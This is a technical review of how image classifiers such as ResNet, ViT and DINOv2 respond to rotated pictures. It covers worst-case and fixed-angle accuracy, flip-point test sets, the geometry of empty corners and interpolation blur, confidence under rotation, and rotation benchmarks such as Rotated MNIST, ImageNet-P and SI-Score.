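| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
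| Full grid, 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both photograph collections, 200 steps of gradient search did about as well as one random guess. Ten random guesses did far better, even though they use only the network's outputs. This surprised researchers working on adversarial examples, because gradient searches reliably find damaging changes when they can alter each pixel separately.

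Engstrom and colleagues looked for the reason by plotting the loss of individual images against the angle and the horizontal shift. A gradient search climbs this surface towards higher loss. On photographs, the surface had many low peaks, and a search that reaches one stops there even if the loss is higher elsewhere. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The researchers suspect that the small number of parameters makes this worse, because a search that can adjust only an angle and two shifts has few ways around a low peak.

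Resisting a gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a classifier tolerates rotation. The success of ten random tries is more worrying for ordinary use, since a shaking camera could produce similar changes without an attacker. Training on rotated images helps a lot on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but much less on ImageNet.

### Are the missing corners to blame?

The networks might have failed because rotation cropped useful content from the corners. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on photographs with a black margin, so that rotation removed nothing, and repeated the search.

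Worst-case accuracy for rotation alone fell from 24.7% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.0% to 23.8% on ImageNet, while accuracy on upright pictures fell by less than 3 points. The share of initially correct pictures that fail within 30° of rotation rose to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on ImageNet. The rotated pictures kept all their content, so lost content can't explain these failures.

It is less clear from the test what does explain them, because the margin introduces a new difference between upright and rotated pictures. The boundary between photograph and margin was always level in training, but rotating the padded picture tilts it. The results for shifts also suggest that the margin itself affects accuracy. With the margin, worst-case accuracy for shifts alone rose from 66.2% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that cropping had lowered accuracy there. On ImageNet it fell from 60.4%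 to 28.0%, even though the shifted photographs were complete.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 replaced the black areas with mirrored parts of the picture. This raised accuracy under one random rotation and shift from 60.8% to 66.4%, so the black areas probably cause some errors. It did not improve worst-case accuracy, which was 5.4% with mirroring and 8.1% with black. The main experiment had given 2.8% with black, so small differences at this level mean little. With either filling, nearly every CIFAR-10 picture has some small rotation and shift that makes the standard network misclassify it.

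### Accuracy at fixed angles

Worst-case tests require many predictions per picture, and a more common test rotates every picture in a test set by the same angle and measures accuracy. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) used the more common test on publicly available networks already trained on ImageNet. These included two ResNets and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and learns how much weight to give each patch when processing the others. The test set was ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures.

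| Network | Upright | 5° | 10° | 25° | 45° | 90° | Mirrored top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 49.7% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 65.9% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.9% | 46.5% | 46.9% |

Rotating the images in the opposite direction changed the results by less than half a point. The deeper ResNet lost slightly less than the shallower one at every angle, and the transformer had no advantage over either. Maheshwari was mainly interested in the small losses. At a 10° tilt, these networks lose between 1.2 and 2.2 points, which is more than the improvement many papers report for a new method.

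These curves show a much smaller drop in accuracy than the worst-case results, although the ResNet-50s in the two studies are almost equally accurate on upright pictures. At 25°, the network classifies 69.4% of pictures correctly. For the ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, the share it classified correctly at every angle within 30° was only 45.0%. Much of the difference arises because accuracy at one angle doesn't include failures at other angles.

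Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023), in *k\* Distribution*, covered the full circle in steps of 30°. They were studying how networks group pictures of the same class internally, and accuracy on rotated pictures was a by-product. Their ResNet-50 gave these results on the same 50,000 pictures:

| Direction | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-clockwise | 76.2% | 53.8% | 40.9% | 51.0% | 28.9% | 29.2% | 51.6% |
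| Clockwise | 76.2% | 54.2% | 39.9% | 50.4% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 51.6% |

The two studies agree closely for upright images and to within about one percentage point at 90°, but they differ widely at the angles in between. Interpolating linearly between Maheshwari's results for 25° and 45° gives about 67% at 30°, about 13 points higher than the 54% that Kotyan and colleagues measured. At 60° the gap is about 16 points.

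The two studies may agree on quarter turns but not at 30° because their software rotates images differently. A quarter turn of a square picture needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners, but at 30° the software has to blend pixels and fill corners. The order of the steps also matters. A common ImageNet recipe shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224. Rotating the finished cut-out by 45° leaves 17% of it empty, while rotating a 256 × 256 picture before cutting leaves only about 7% empty. The choice of interpolation could add to the difference. An accuracy figure such as 54% for ResNet-50 at 30° therefore depends on the rotation software as well as the network.

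### Does accuracy recover at 90° and 180°?

In the full-circle results, accuracy rises from about 40% at 60° to 51% at 90°, then falls to 29% and returns to 52% at 180°. Much of the recovery probably comes from differences in the pixels, such as blank padding at other angles, rather than from the network finding sideways and upside-down pictures easier. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated photographs only by multiples of 90° because this padding could confound the results.

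Comparing only angles with equal damage separates the effect of orientation from the effect of the damage. A 120° turn is a 30° turn followed by an exact quarter turn, so it blends the pixels in the same way and leaves equally large corners, about 15% of the frame. A 60° turn also does the same damage, because it is a quarter turn followed by 30° back. At angles with this damage, the ResNet-50 of Kotyan and colleagues scores 54% at 30°, 40% at 60° and 29% at both 120° and 150°. At the undamaged angles, it scores 76% upright, 51% at 90° and 52% at 180°. In both series, accuracy falls until somewhere around 90° to 120° and then levels off.

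The mirrored pictures in Maheshwari's experiment support this reading. Mirroring a picture from top to bottom and then from left to right is the same as turning it by 180°. Left-to-right mirroring lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on upright pictures by only 0.2 points, so its accuracy on pictures mirrored from top to bottom should be close to its accuracy after a half turn. Its accuracy on the top-to-bottom mirrored pictures is 51.6%, the same figure Kotyan and colleagues measured directly for a half turn. For all three networks in Maheshwari's table, turning a picture upside down appears to lower accuracy no more than turning it on its side.

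Individual classes behave differently, however. Kotyan and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories with 80 pictures each, and six of them show how much the average conceals:

| Category | Upright | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 100% | 50% | 8% | 90% |
| Bicycle | 98% | 85% | 21% | 86% |
| Car | 94% | 29% | 11% | 69% |
| Dog | 95% | 78% | 23% | 70% |
| Elephant | 99% | 65% | 4% | 69% |
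| Truck | 99% | 58% | 9% | 60% |

Accuracy on aeroplanes and cars recovers at 180°. Neither a quarter turn nor a half turn damages the pixels, so the rise from 50% to 90% for aeroplanes must come from the orientation itself. The long horizontal outline that an aeroplane keeps when upside down may help. Accuracy on dogs is slightly lower after a half turn than after a quarter turn, but the difference is only six of 80 pictures.

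Accuracy on rotated images differs between classes, so an overall accuracy curve may not show how well a classifier handles a particular class. A ResNet-50 that is about 51% accurate on sideways pictures overall may recognise most sideways bicycles but miss most sideways cars.

### Newer networks

More recent results are mostly averages over a range of angles. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make trained networks less sensitive to rotation. For comparison, they also measured the unmodified networks, including DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images and released in 2023. The table gives accuracy on randomly rotated ImageNet images.

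| Network | Upright | Within ±15° | Within ±30° | Within ±45° | Within ±60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.7% | 79.0% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 80.4% |

DINOv2 loses only 3.9 points of accuracy over the widest range, ±60°, compared with 9.0 for ViT-B/16 and 7.2 for ResNet-50. These averages include many small tilts, so they understate the loss at larger ones. Three quarters of the angles within ±60° also lie within ±45°, so the accuracy between 45° and 60° can be calculated from the averages for the two ranges. For DINOv2 it is (80.4 − 0.75 × 81.8) / 0.25, or about 76%, a loss of around 8 points. ViT-B/16 falls to about 66% and ResNet-50 to about 63%, a loss of around 15 points each.

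Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet before testing them. If that training included rotated pictures, it would have raised the figures. Their ResNet-50 lost 2.8 points under random rotations within 30°, while Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 8.1. The comparison between DINOv2 and the other two networks is more reliable because all three went through the same experiment, but it doesn't measure the worst case. DINOv2 averaged 82.8% within ±30°, but the share of pictures it gets right at every angle could be much smaller.

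A network's internal features, the numbers a classifier uses to make its decision, can also change a lot when accuracy doesn't. Qiu and colleagues rotated printed and handwritten characters and measured how closely the features of each rotated character matched those of the original. They tested DINOv2 and two networks trained on captioned pictures, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP. The features stayed similar up to about 30° and became less similar at larger angles. DINOv2's features changed the most, especially for characters in Times New Roman, while SigLIP's stayed relatively similar.

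DINOv2 is the most stable network in the accuracy comparison but the least stable in the feature comparison. These results are compatible because Qiu and colleagues used letters and a larger version of DINOv2, and because a classifier can ignore changes in features that don't help to distinguish its classes. Similarity of features is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

Rotation can harm performance much more on tasks that depend on position than on classification. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test of segmentation, in which a program labels every region of a picture. The researchers rotated each picture by 90°, ran DINOv2 on it, rotated the resulting grid of features back and passed it to a simple labelling program. The overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Shifting the picture, with the part that left the frame wrapped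 around to the opposite side, had almost no effect.

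## What distribution of images does rotation produce?

Rotated test images follow a different distribution from the original images, and the difference depends on how the tester chooses the angles. Let P be the distribution of the original images, most of which are upright, and let x be an image drawn from P.

In a fixed-angle distribution, every image turns by the same angle α:

x → R_α x

Maheshwari's accuracy figures at 5°, 10° and 25° each describe one distribution of this type. In a random-angle distribution, each image turns by its own angle Θ, which the tester draws uniformly between two limits, such as −t and t, without regard to the picture:

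x → R_Θ x

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses several of these, with MNIST digits turned by random angles within bands 60° wide. In the flip-point distribution, each image turns to its own flip angle for a chosen classifier f. If s(x) is the flip angle with a sign for its direction, then

x → R_s(x) x, for images with φ(x) < ∞

A random-angle distribution is an even mixture of fixed-angle distributions, so random-rotation accuracy is the average of the fixed-angle accuracies over the range. Those accuracies don't determine how a classifier performs on flip-point images, because the angle of a flip-point image depends on the image being rotated.

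### What is peculiar about flip points

A fixed-angle or random-angle test set is the same for every classifier, but a flip-point set is specific to the classifier used to make it. That classifier agrees with its original predictions on 0% of the set, because the tester stopped rotating each image as soon as the prediction changed. The agreement rate is 0% whether the classifier flips at 2° or at 100°, so only the angles measure its tolerance of rotation.

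Accuracy on the set is hardly more useful. If rotation doesn't change the correct labels, the classifier is wrong about every image that it classified correctly when upright. It can be right only about images that it got wrong when upright, so a classifier with many upright errors can score higher than one with none.

Flip-point images also lie just past a decision boundary, the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score. Most networks use a formula called softmax to convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and researchers usually call the highest probability the network's confidence. When two classes tie, neither can have a probability above 50%, so a flip-point image will have a confidence of about 50% or less if the scores change smoothly with the angle and the search uses small steps. Turning the image a few degrees further may produce a much more confident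 mistake.

The set excludes images whose classification never flips or flips only beyond the range searched. The more rotation a classifier tolerates, the fewer images remain, and the more unusual they are.

Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles*, built a set very close to this definition. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Starting from the 60,000 training pictures, they rotated pictures until the network's prediction went from correct to incorrect, within a range they had checked by eye, and kept only the failures. Of the 9,920 failures in their results, the network labelled 2,751 as T-shirts or tops but only 335 as coats, although the training set has equal numbers of both.

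The researchers then measured how unusual the network's activity was for the failures. They compared the activity of neurons in its second-to-last layer with the activity that training pictures of the predicted class produce, using a distance measure that is larger when the pattern is less likely.

| Predicted class | Average distance, training pictures | Average distance, rotated failures |
|---|---|---|
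| Trousers | 534 | 1,673 |
| T-shirt or top | 458 | 1,366 |
| Bag | 579 | 794 |
| Sandal | 595 | 675 |

A rotated picture that the network classified as trousers almost always produced more unusual activity than a real training picture of trousers. For sandals, the two groups overlapped heavily. In a random pair of one rotated and one real picture, the rotated one was more unusual only about 63% of the time. A detector of unusual activity would therefore miss many of the rotated pictures wrongly classified as sandals. The experiment used a single network, so the pattern across classes could differ in another.

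### Five images and two classifiers

A flip-point set cannot fairly rank classifiers. Suppose classifiers A and B both label five upright images correctly. With each classifier, the prediction for an image becomes wrong at the same angle whether the image is rotated clockwise or counterclockwise, and it stays wrong at all larger angles tested.

| Image | Flip angle for A | Flip angle for B | B on A's flip-point image | A on B's flip-point image |
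|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 25° | right | wrong |
| 2 | 15° | 40° | right | wrong |
| 3 | 20° | 12° | wrong | right |
| 4 | 35° | 50° | right | wrong |
| 5 | never | 30° | no such image | right |

A's set has four images, on which A scores 0% and B scores 75%. On B's set, A scores 40% and B scores 0%. Each classifier does worse than the other on its own set, so if only one set were published, the choice of set would determine the ranking.

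Testing each classifier on the other's set is fairer, and here B scores 75% and A scores 40%. But this still slightly favours B, because A's set leaves out image 5, which A classifies correctly at every angle, so B is never tested on it. Across all five images, B tolerates more rotation on three and A on two. Testing both classifiers on a common set avoids this problem. If every image is rotated by 20°, A gets two of the five right and B gets four. Comparing the two lists of flip angles is better still, since it also shows on which images A tolerates more rotation.

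The same difficulty arises in testing language models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies benchmarks that keep only the questions that few models on a panel can answer. It proves that a panel member scores no higher on the questions kept using its own vote than on those kept when an outside model votes in its place, as long as the answers counted as votes are also the ones scored. A flip-point set resembles a benchmark filtered by a one-member panel, but it depends even more on the classifier, which also determines how far each image is rotated.

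Using a third classifier's flip points as a common set may not be neutral either. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language datasets against each of 18 models, removing the examples that were easy given that model's internal representations. The ranking of the tested models changed with the filtering model, and models built on the same pretrained base as the filter did disproportionately badly. By analogy, flip points found with one ResNet could disadvantage other ResNets, though neither study tested images.

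Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favoured examples on which human labellers disagreed. Rotation could similarly favour images with doubtful labels. A classifier that recognises a 6 at every moderate tilt will flip only when the digit is nearly upside down, where people would also read it as a 9. A better classifier may therefore have a larger share of doubtful labels in its flip-point set.

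### Empty corners and blur

Rotating an image digitally also damages it, and the damage does not grow steadily with the angle. The share of the frame left empty has a simple formula.

Take a square frame with sides of length 1 and turn the picture inside it by θ, between 0° and 90°. Four right-angled triangles at the corners of the frame are left empty, and the picture's own four corners stick out. All eight triangles have the same size, because the frame and the picture are identical squares with the same centre. Let h be the longest side of each triangle. Going along one edge of the frame, there is a short side of one empty triangle (h cos θ), then the base of a corner that sticks out (h), then a short side of the next empty triangle (h sin θ). These add up to the whole edge:

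h (1 + sin θ + cos θ) = 1

The four empty triangles together have an area of 2h² sin θ cos θ. Since 2 sin θ cos θ = (sin θ + cos θ)² − 1, this becomes

empty share = (sin θ + cos θ − 1) / (sin θ + cos θ + 1) = 1 − 2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)

The empty share of the frame is 15.5% at 30° and peaks at 17.2% at 45°. It falls to zero at 90°, and the pattern repeats every quarter turn. An equal share of the original picture falls outside the frame. A test set rotated by random angles therefore mixes pictures with very different amounts of damage. Averaged over the full circle, the empty share is 1 − 4 ln 2 / π, or about 11.7%.

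Interpolation adds blur. In a chessboard pattern of single black and white pixels, a sampling point that falls exactly on a pixel keeps the full contrast, but one midway between four pixels becomes grey because bilinear interpolation averages two black and two white values. For random grain, in which each pixel varies independently, bilinear interpolation removes five ninths of the variance on average, which is about a third of the contrast. Large shapes lose much less contrast because neighbouring pixels inside them are already similar.

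A quarter turn avoids the corner damage and blur that also affect accuracy at 45°, so accuracy at 90° measures the effect of orientation alone. Engstrom and colleagues tried black margins, but these don't isolate orientation in the same way because their edges tilt with the picture.

Cropping removes the empty corners but also makes objects appear larger. Woehrer cut each rotated photograph down to the largest upright rectangle that fitted inside it. For a square picture, this keeps 1 / (1 + sin 2θ) of the area, or 54% at 30°. Enlarging that crop to fill the frame makes objects appear about 37% larger. A circular mask is a cleaner control if the tester also applies it to upright pictures, since every picture then has the same black corners. The mask covers 21% of the frame.

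Networks can also detect traces that people can't see. Woehrer trained networks to estimate the angle of rotated photographs, and one of them had an average error of only 2.84°. Saving the test pictures again as JPEG files, which hid the compression grid that rotation had tilted, raised its error to 24.45°. The same network could even estimate the angle of pure noise that had been heavily JPEG-compressed and then rotated. Ignoring whole quarter turns, its estimates were within 5° of the truth 96% of the time, compared with 13% when the noise had no grid and 11% by chance.

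Training a classifier to name objects does not reward it for working out the angle of rotation, so the grid is unlikely to explain most changes in its predictions. The grid matters more when the training set includes rotated images, because a network might then learn to recognise digital rotation from the traces it leaves instead of from the tilted scene.

### When does turning a picture change its label?

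*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) offers a useful way to sort rotations. It considers one picture and one transformation at a time. Let p(x) be the probability density of the picture x in the original distribution and y(x) its true label. For a classifier whose answer never changes under rotation, the definitions become:

- correct, if p(R_θ x) > 0 and y(R_θ x) = y(x)
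- incorrect, if p(R_θ x) > 0 and y(R_θ x) ≠ y(x)
- extrinsic, if p(R_θ x) = 0

A centred ball or an aerial view of a field belongs to the correct case, because its rotated versions are as ordinary as the original. A 6 turned by 180° belongs to the incorrect case if it then looks like an ordinary 9. An upside-down lorry is extrinsic if no such photograph could occur in the original distribution. The extrinsic case has no sharp boundary in real collections, since slightly tilted photographs do occur, though less often than upright ones.

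The incorrect case limits how accurate a fully invariant classifier can be. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of all ten digits and every 9 is an exact upside-down 6. An invariant classifier must give a 6 and its upside-down 9 the same answer, so it gets at least half of the 6s and 9s wrong, or 10% of the collection. Its confidence on these digits should therefore be 50%. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the gap between confidence and accuracy in cases like this. Its experiments show that a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's can widen the gap.

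How often does a photograph stay ordinary when it turns? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rotation Has Two Sides*, labelled the CIFAR-10 training images by hand, marking those with no definite orientation. On average, 9.1% of the images in a class qualified, but the classes differed widely:

| Cat | Bird | Plane | Frog | Dog | Deer | Truck | Ship | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
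| 18.5% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 7.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

Many of the planes and birds were photographed from below against the sky, with no ground to show which way was up. Other images without a definite orientation showed animals in odd postures or objects from far away. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell which of four quarter turns an image had undergone. In nearly all classes, the network was much less accurate on the images that their automatic method had labeled as having no definite orientation. A 90° turn therefore takes almost every car image out of the original distribution but leaves nearly a fifth of the cat images inside it.

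The safe range can also differ between pictures of the same thing. In *Learning to Transform for Generalizable Instance-wise Invariance*, Singhal, Esteves and colleagues made a small dataset by rotating images of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. Upright and upside-down copies of a character count as different classes. In one version, each class covers tilts of up to 90° either way, so the classes meet at the horizontal. A copy tilted 80° left of upright can turn only 10° further left before its label changes, but it can turn 170° to the right. No single safe range works for the whole dataset, and a method that tried to learn one learned a range of zero. Singhal and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a separate range for each picture.

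Outside such artificial datasets, rotation mainly changes the labels of digits, letters, arrows and other symbols whose meaning depends on their orientation. These changes matter little when random angles are limited to 30°, but turning every digit by 180° makes the 6s and 9s hard to score.

### Does confidence fall as the angle grows?

Ideally, a classifier would become less confident as rotation makes it less accurate. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar an image looks, could also raise an alarm. Whether it should do so for a rotated dog depends on what the detector is for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, treats altered images of known classes as in-distribution because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog. Under that convention, flagging a rotated dog would be a false alarm. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that existing detectors respond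 to such alterations anyway, though its evidence comes from corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, not from rotation. It also describes a convention that suits safety work best, under which a detector should flag an altered image only if the classifier gets it wrong.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an influential early test with rotated MNIST digits. It compares ordinary softmax confidence with several other ways of estimating uncertainty. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out upright digits. The ensembles combine ten separately trained networks, and the Bayesian methods replace a network's fixed parameters with a range of plausible values.

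Accuracy fell with rotation by similar amounts under every method, but the quality of the predicted probabilities differed much more. The researchers measured this quality with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities and the truth. Temperature scaling worked well on upright digits but did worse than nearly all the other methods on strongly shifted ones, so good calibration on upright images does not guarantee good calibration on rotated ones. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the least accurate on upright digits but made far fewer confident mistakes on shifted ones. The ranking was different on photographs, where ensembles did best, but the shifts there were distortions such as blur.

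Later studies often measure entropy, which is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) tested probabilistic circuits, which represent probabilities through networks of sums and products, on MNIST digits rotated from 0° to 90° in steps of 5°. Adding a method for tracking uncertainty gave higher entropy at large angles with no loss of accuracy. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) reports a similar rise in entropy for a new Bayesian method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Several older methods were already uncertain at small angles, where there was little reason for uncertainty.

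These are averages over whole test sets, and a single image can behave quite differently. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) rotates one handwritten 1 from 0° to 180° and classifies it with LeNet, a small convolutional network. The network's prediction is correct at small angles, 7 between 70° and 100°, and 5 between 110° and 130°, all with high confidence. Confidence has to dip at each change, where the old and new predictions tie, but it then recovers while the prediction is wrong. A rule that rejects low-confidence images would catch this digit near its flip angle but miss it 20° later.

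Confidence can also rise again across a whole dataset. In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) tested Fashion-MNIST with the energy score, log Σ exp(score), which adds up the evidence for all the classes. They also estimated uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and repeating the prediction. Both measures showed confidence rising again near 90°. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's alignment, which lets sideways clothes strongly activate the network's detectors for horizontal edges. The absence of blur at 90° may add to the effect. Empty corners cannot explain it, because the pictures have black backgrounds.

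A model can also be more confident when an image is rotated than when it is upright. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* found that choosing the angle with the highest confidence could rotate images that were already upright, which is a problem for methods that use confidence or OOD scores to straighten images.

A good detector should produce some of these reversals. Distribution shift doesn't always increase steadily with the angle, although many studies assume it does. A 0 or an 8 turned by 180° looks much like an ordinary digit again, and a bird against the sky may never have left the original distribution. The confident 7 at 80°, however, was an error, because the digit was still a 1.

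## Which benchmarks test recognition of rotated images, and what do they show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test images with a fixed scoring method, so researchers can use it to compare models tested separately. Rotation benchmarks may turn a digit, a whole photograph or an object cut out of one. Their criteria for success also differ. A classifier usually has to give the right label, or at least the same label it gave before the rotation. Models that take both images and text may also have to answer other questions, such as which way up a picture is.

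### Rotated MNIST

"Rotated MNIST" can mean either of two quite different tests. In one of them, from *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) rotated each digit by its own random angle, anywhere in the full circle. They used 12,000 digits for training and 50,000 for testing, and scored methods by error rate. An SVM with a radial basis function kernel, a good method at the time, misclassified about 11% of the test digits, compared with about 3% on an upright version with the same number of training digits.

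The training digits in this version are rotated in the same way as the test digits, so there is no distribution shift. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method learns from rotated examples, not how well a classifier trained on upright digits recognizes rotated ones. Some errors may also be unavoidable, because the rotations cover the full circle and an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

The other version uses fixed angles. In *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders* (2015), Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues made six copies of a set of 1,000 digit images, rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. Each copy is a *domain*, a group of images that share one distribution. A model trains on five domains and is tested on the sixth, which contains the training images at a new angle. DomainBed, a software suite from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost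 Domain Generalization* (2020), uses the same six angles but divides all 70,000 MNIST images among them, so no image appears at more than one angle.

Ordinary training on the pooled domains reached an average accuracy of 98.0% in DomainBed, and specialised methods did hardly any better. Accuracy was about 99% when the test domain was one of the four middle angles and about 96% when it was 0° or 75°. This makes sense because only the middle angles have training angles on both sides. Even so, no test digit is more than 15° from a training angle. The benchmark leaves little room for improvement, and it mostly tests whether a model can fill small gaps between familiar angles.

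Training on upright digits and testing on rotated ones comes closer to what a flip angle measures. Ovadia and colleagues did this in their tests of confidence. In 2026, Lindner and colleagues built a harder variant that rotates digits by any angle, slants them, and changes their size by a factor of up to 1.8. A low score on that variant may have little to do with rotation. An accuracy on "rotated MNIST" is hard to interpret without knowing the range of angles, whether the training digits were rotated, and what else changed.

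### ImageNet-P: counting changes between frames

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a benchmark of stability. For each ImageNet validation picture, it contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which one property changes a little at a time. Rotation is one of ten such changes. Another, "tilt", imitates a slight 3D change of viewpoint rather than in-plane rotation.

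The score depends on how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = (number of neighbouring frames with different predictions) / (m (n − 1))

Some changes are harder to withstand than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet on the same sequences. This ratio is the flip rate, and its average over the ten changes is the mean flip rate. A mean flip rate of 58% means a network changes its prediction, on average, a little over half as often as AlexNet.

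Like the flip angle, the flip probability compares a classifier with itself and needs no labels. However, the two can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose that a sequence runs from 0° to 30° in steps of 1°, and consider two invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Behaviour | First change | Changes in 30 steps | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Changes its prediction at 2° and keeps the new one | 2° | 1 | 3.3% |
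| B | Keeps its prediction up to 24°, then switches between two labels at every step | 25° | 6 | 20% |

B tolerates far more rotation, but A has the better score. The flip probability is more useful for video, where a label that flickers from frame to frame is itself a nuisance, than for finding out how far a camera can tilt before the classifier fails. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would get a perfect score.

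In the 2019 results, a ResNet-18 changed its prediction between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames as the picture gradually changed size, or almost five times in 30 steps. Among larger networks, the mean flip rate was 58.0% for ResNet-50 and 52.4% for ResNeXt-50, a variant that processes each layer's input along many parallel paths. A much larger ResNeXt-101 reached 43.2%. Rotation makes up only a tenth of each average, so a network could improve its mean flip rate considerably without becoming more stable under rotation.

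Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the changes in ImageNet-P, because the benchmark is meant to test stability under unfamiliar ones. In practice, it is hard to say which training methods do this. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports a significant improvement on ImageNet-P from a method that includes RandAugment, which randomly alters training images. Rotation is one of the alterations, so part of the improvement may come from training on rotated images.

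### SI-Score: turning only the object

SI-Score rotates only the object in a picture, which avoids the empty corners left by rotating a whole photograph. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the dataset, and *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare types of network. The researchers cut 614 objects, from 62 classes, out of real photographs and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds. In the rotation set, the object sits in the centre at one of four sizes and one of 18 angles, from 1° to 341° in steps of 20°. The set has 39,540 pictures, and the usual score is accuracy over all of them.

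The background stays level, so the test corresponds to a chair lying on its side in an upright room. A tilted camera would turn the chair and the room together. A classifier that relies on the surroundings could find either case harder, and SI-Score measures only one of them. (Other benchmarks turn the object in three dimensions, which also changes the parts of it that are visible.)

The score mostly reflects performance on large rotations, because only five of the 18 angles lie within 45° of upright and only one lies within 15°. The set of pictures may also vary with the angle, because the researchers kept only pictures with at least 95% of the object inside the frame. A long object that fits when upright may stick out when it lies diagonally, which would exclude that picture.

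Yung and colleagues compared networks by relative accuracy, which is a network's accuracy at each angle as a percentage of its best accuracy at any angle. This removes differences in how well the networks recognise pasted objects overall. Most of the remaining differences were small. For example, a vision transformer and a ResNet with similar ImageNet accuracy were about equally tolerant of rotation after training on ImageNet alone, and the transformer was slightly more tolerant after training on a larger collection. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that more pre-training data made its networks less sensitive to the angle.

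Two versions of CLIP, which were trained on captioned pictures from the web, kept more of their accuracy under rotation than a standard ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 was more than ten percentage points more accurate on ImageNet itself. The CLIP version built on a ResNet was more tolerant of rotation than the one built on a vision transformer, so the training data probably mattered more here than the architecture.

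Lindner and colleagues (2026) measured absolute accuracy on the rotation set, as a baseline for methods that straighten an image before classifying it. Without straightening, a ViT-B/16 scored 38.8% and a ResNet-50 scored 48.0%. These low scores alone can't tell us how much accuracy was lost to rotation, because cut-out objects on unfamiliar backgrounds are harder to recognise than ordinary photographs even when upright. A fair measure of the loss would need each network's accuracy on the same pasted objects at 1°. The 9-point gap between the networks may also reflect the ViT being worse at recognising pasted objects, rather than at tolerating rotation.

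### CNS-Bench: where does each image first fail?

None of these scores records the point at which a classifier fails on an individual picture. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) does record it, but for 14 gradual shifts that don't include rotation. Eight change the style of a picture, for example towards a cartoon, painting or tattoo, and six add weather or haze, such as snow, fog or a sandstorm.

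The pictures come from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each shift, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's parameters. They control the severity with a single number s:

θ* = θ + s · θ_adapter

Here θ stands for the generator's original parameters. At s = 0, the generator produces an ordinary picture of a dog, for example, and as s grows, the same scene fills with snow. The generator builds each image in many small steps, and the adapter stays off for the first quarter of them to keep the layout roughly the same. The final benchmark has 192,168 pictures, with 32,028 at each of six severities, including zero.

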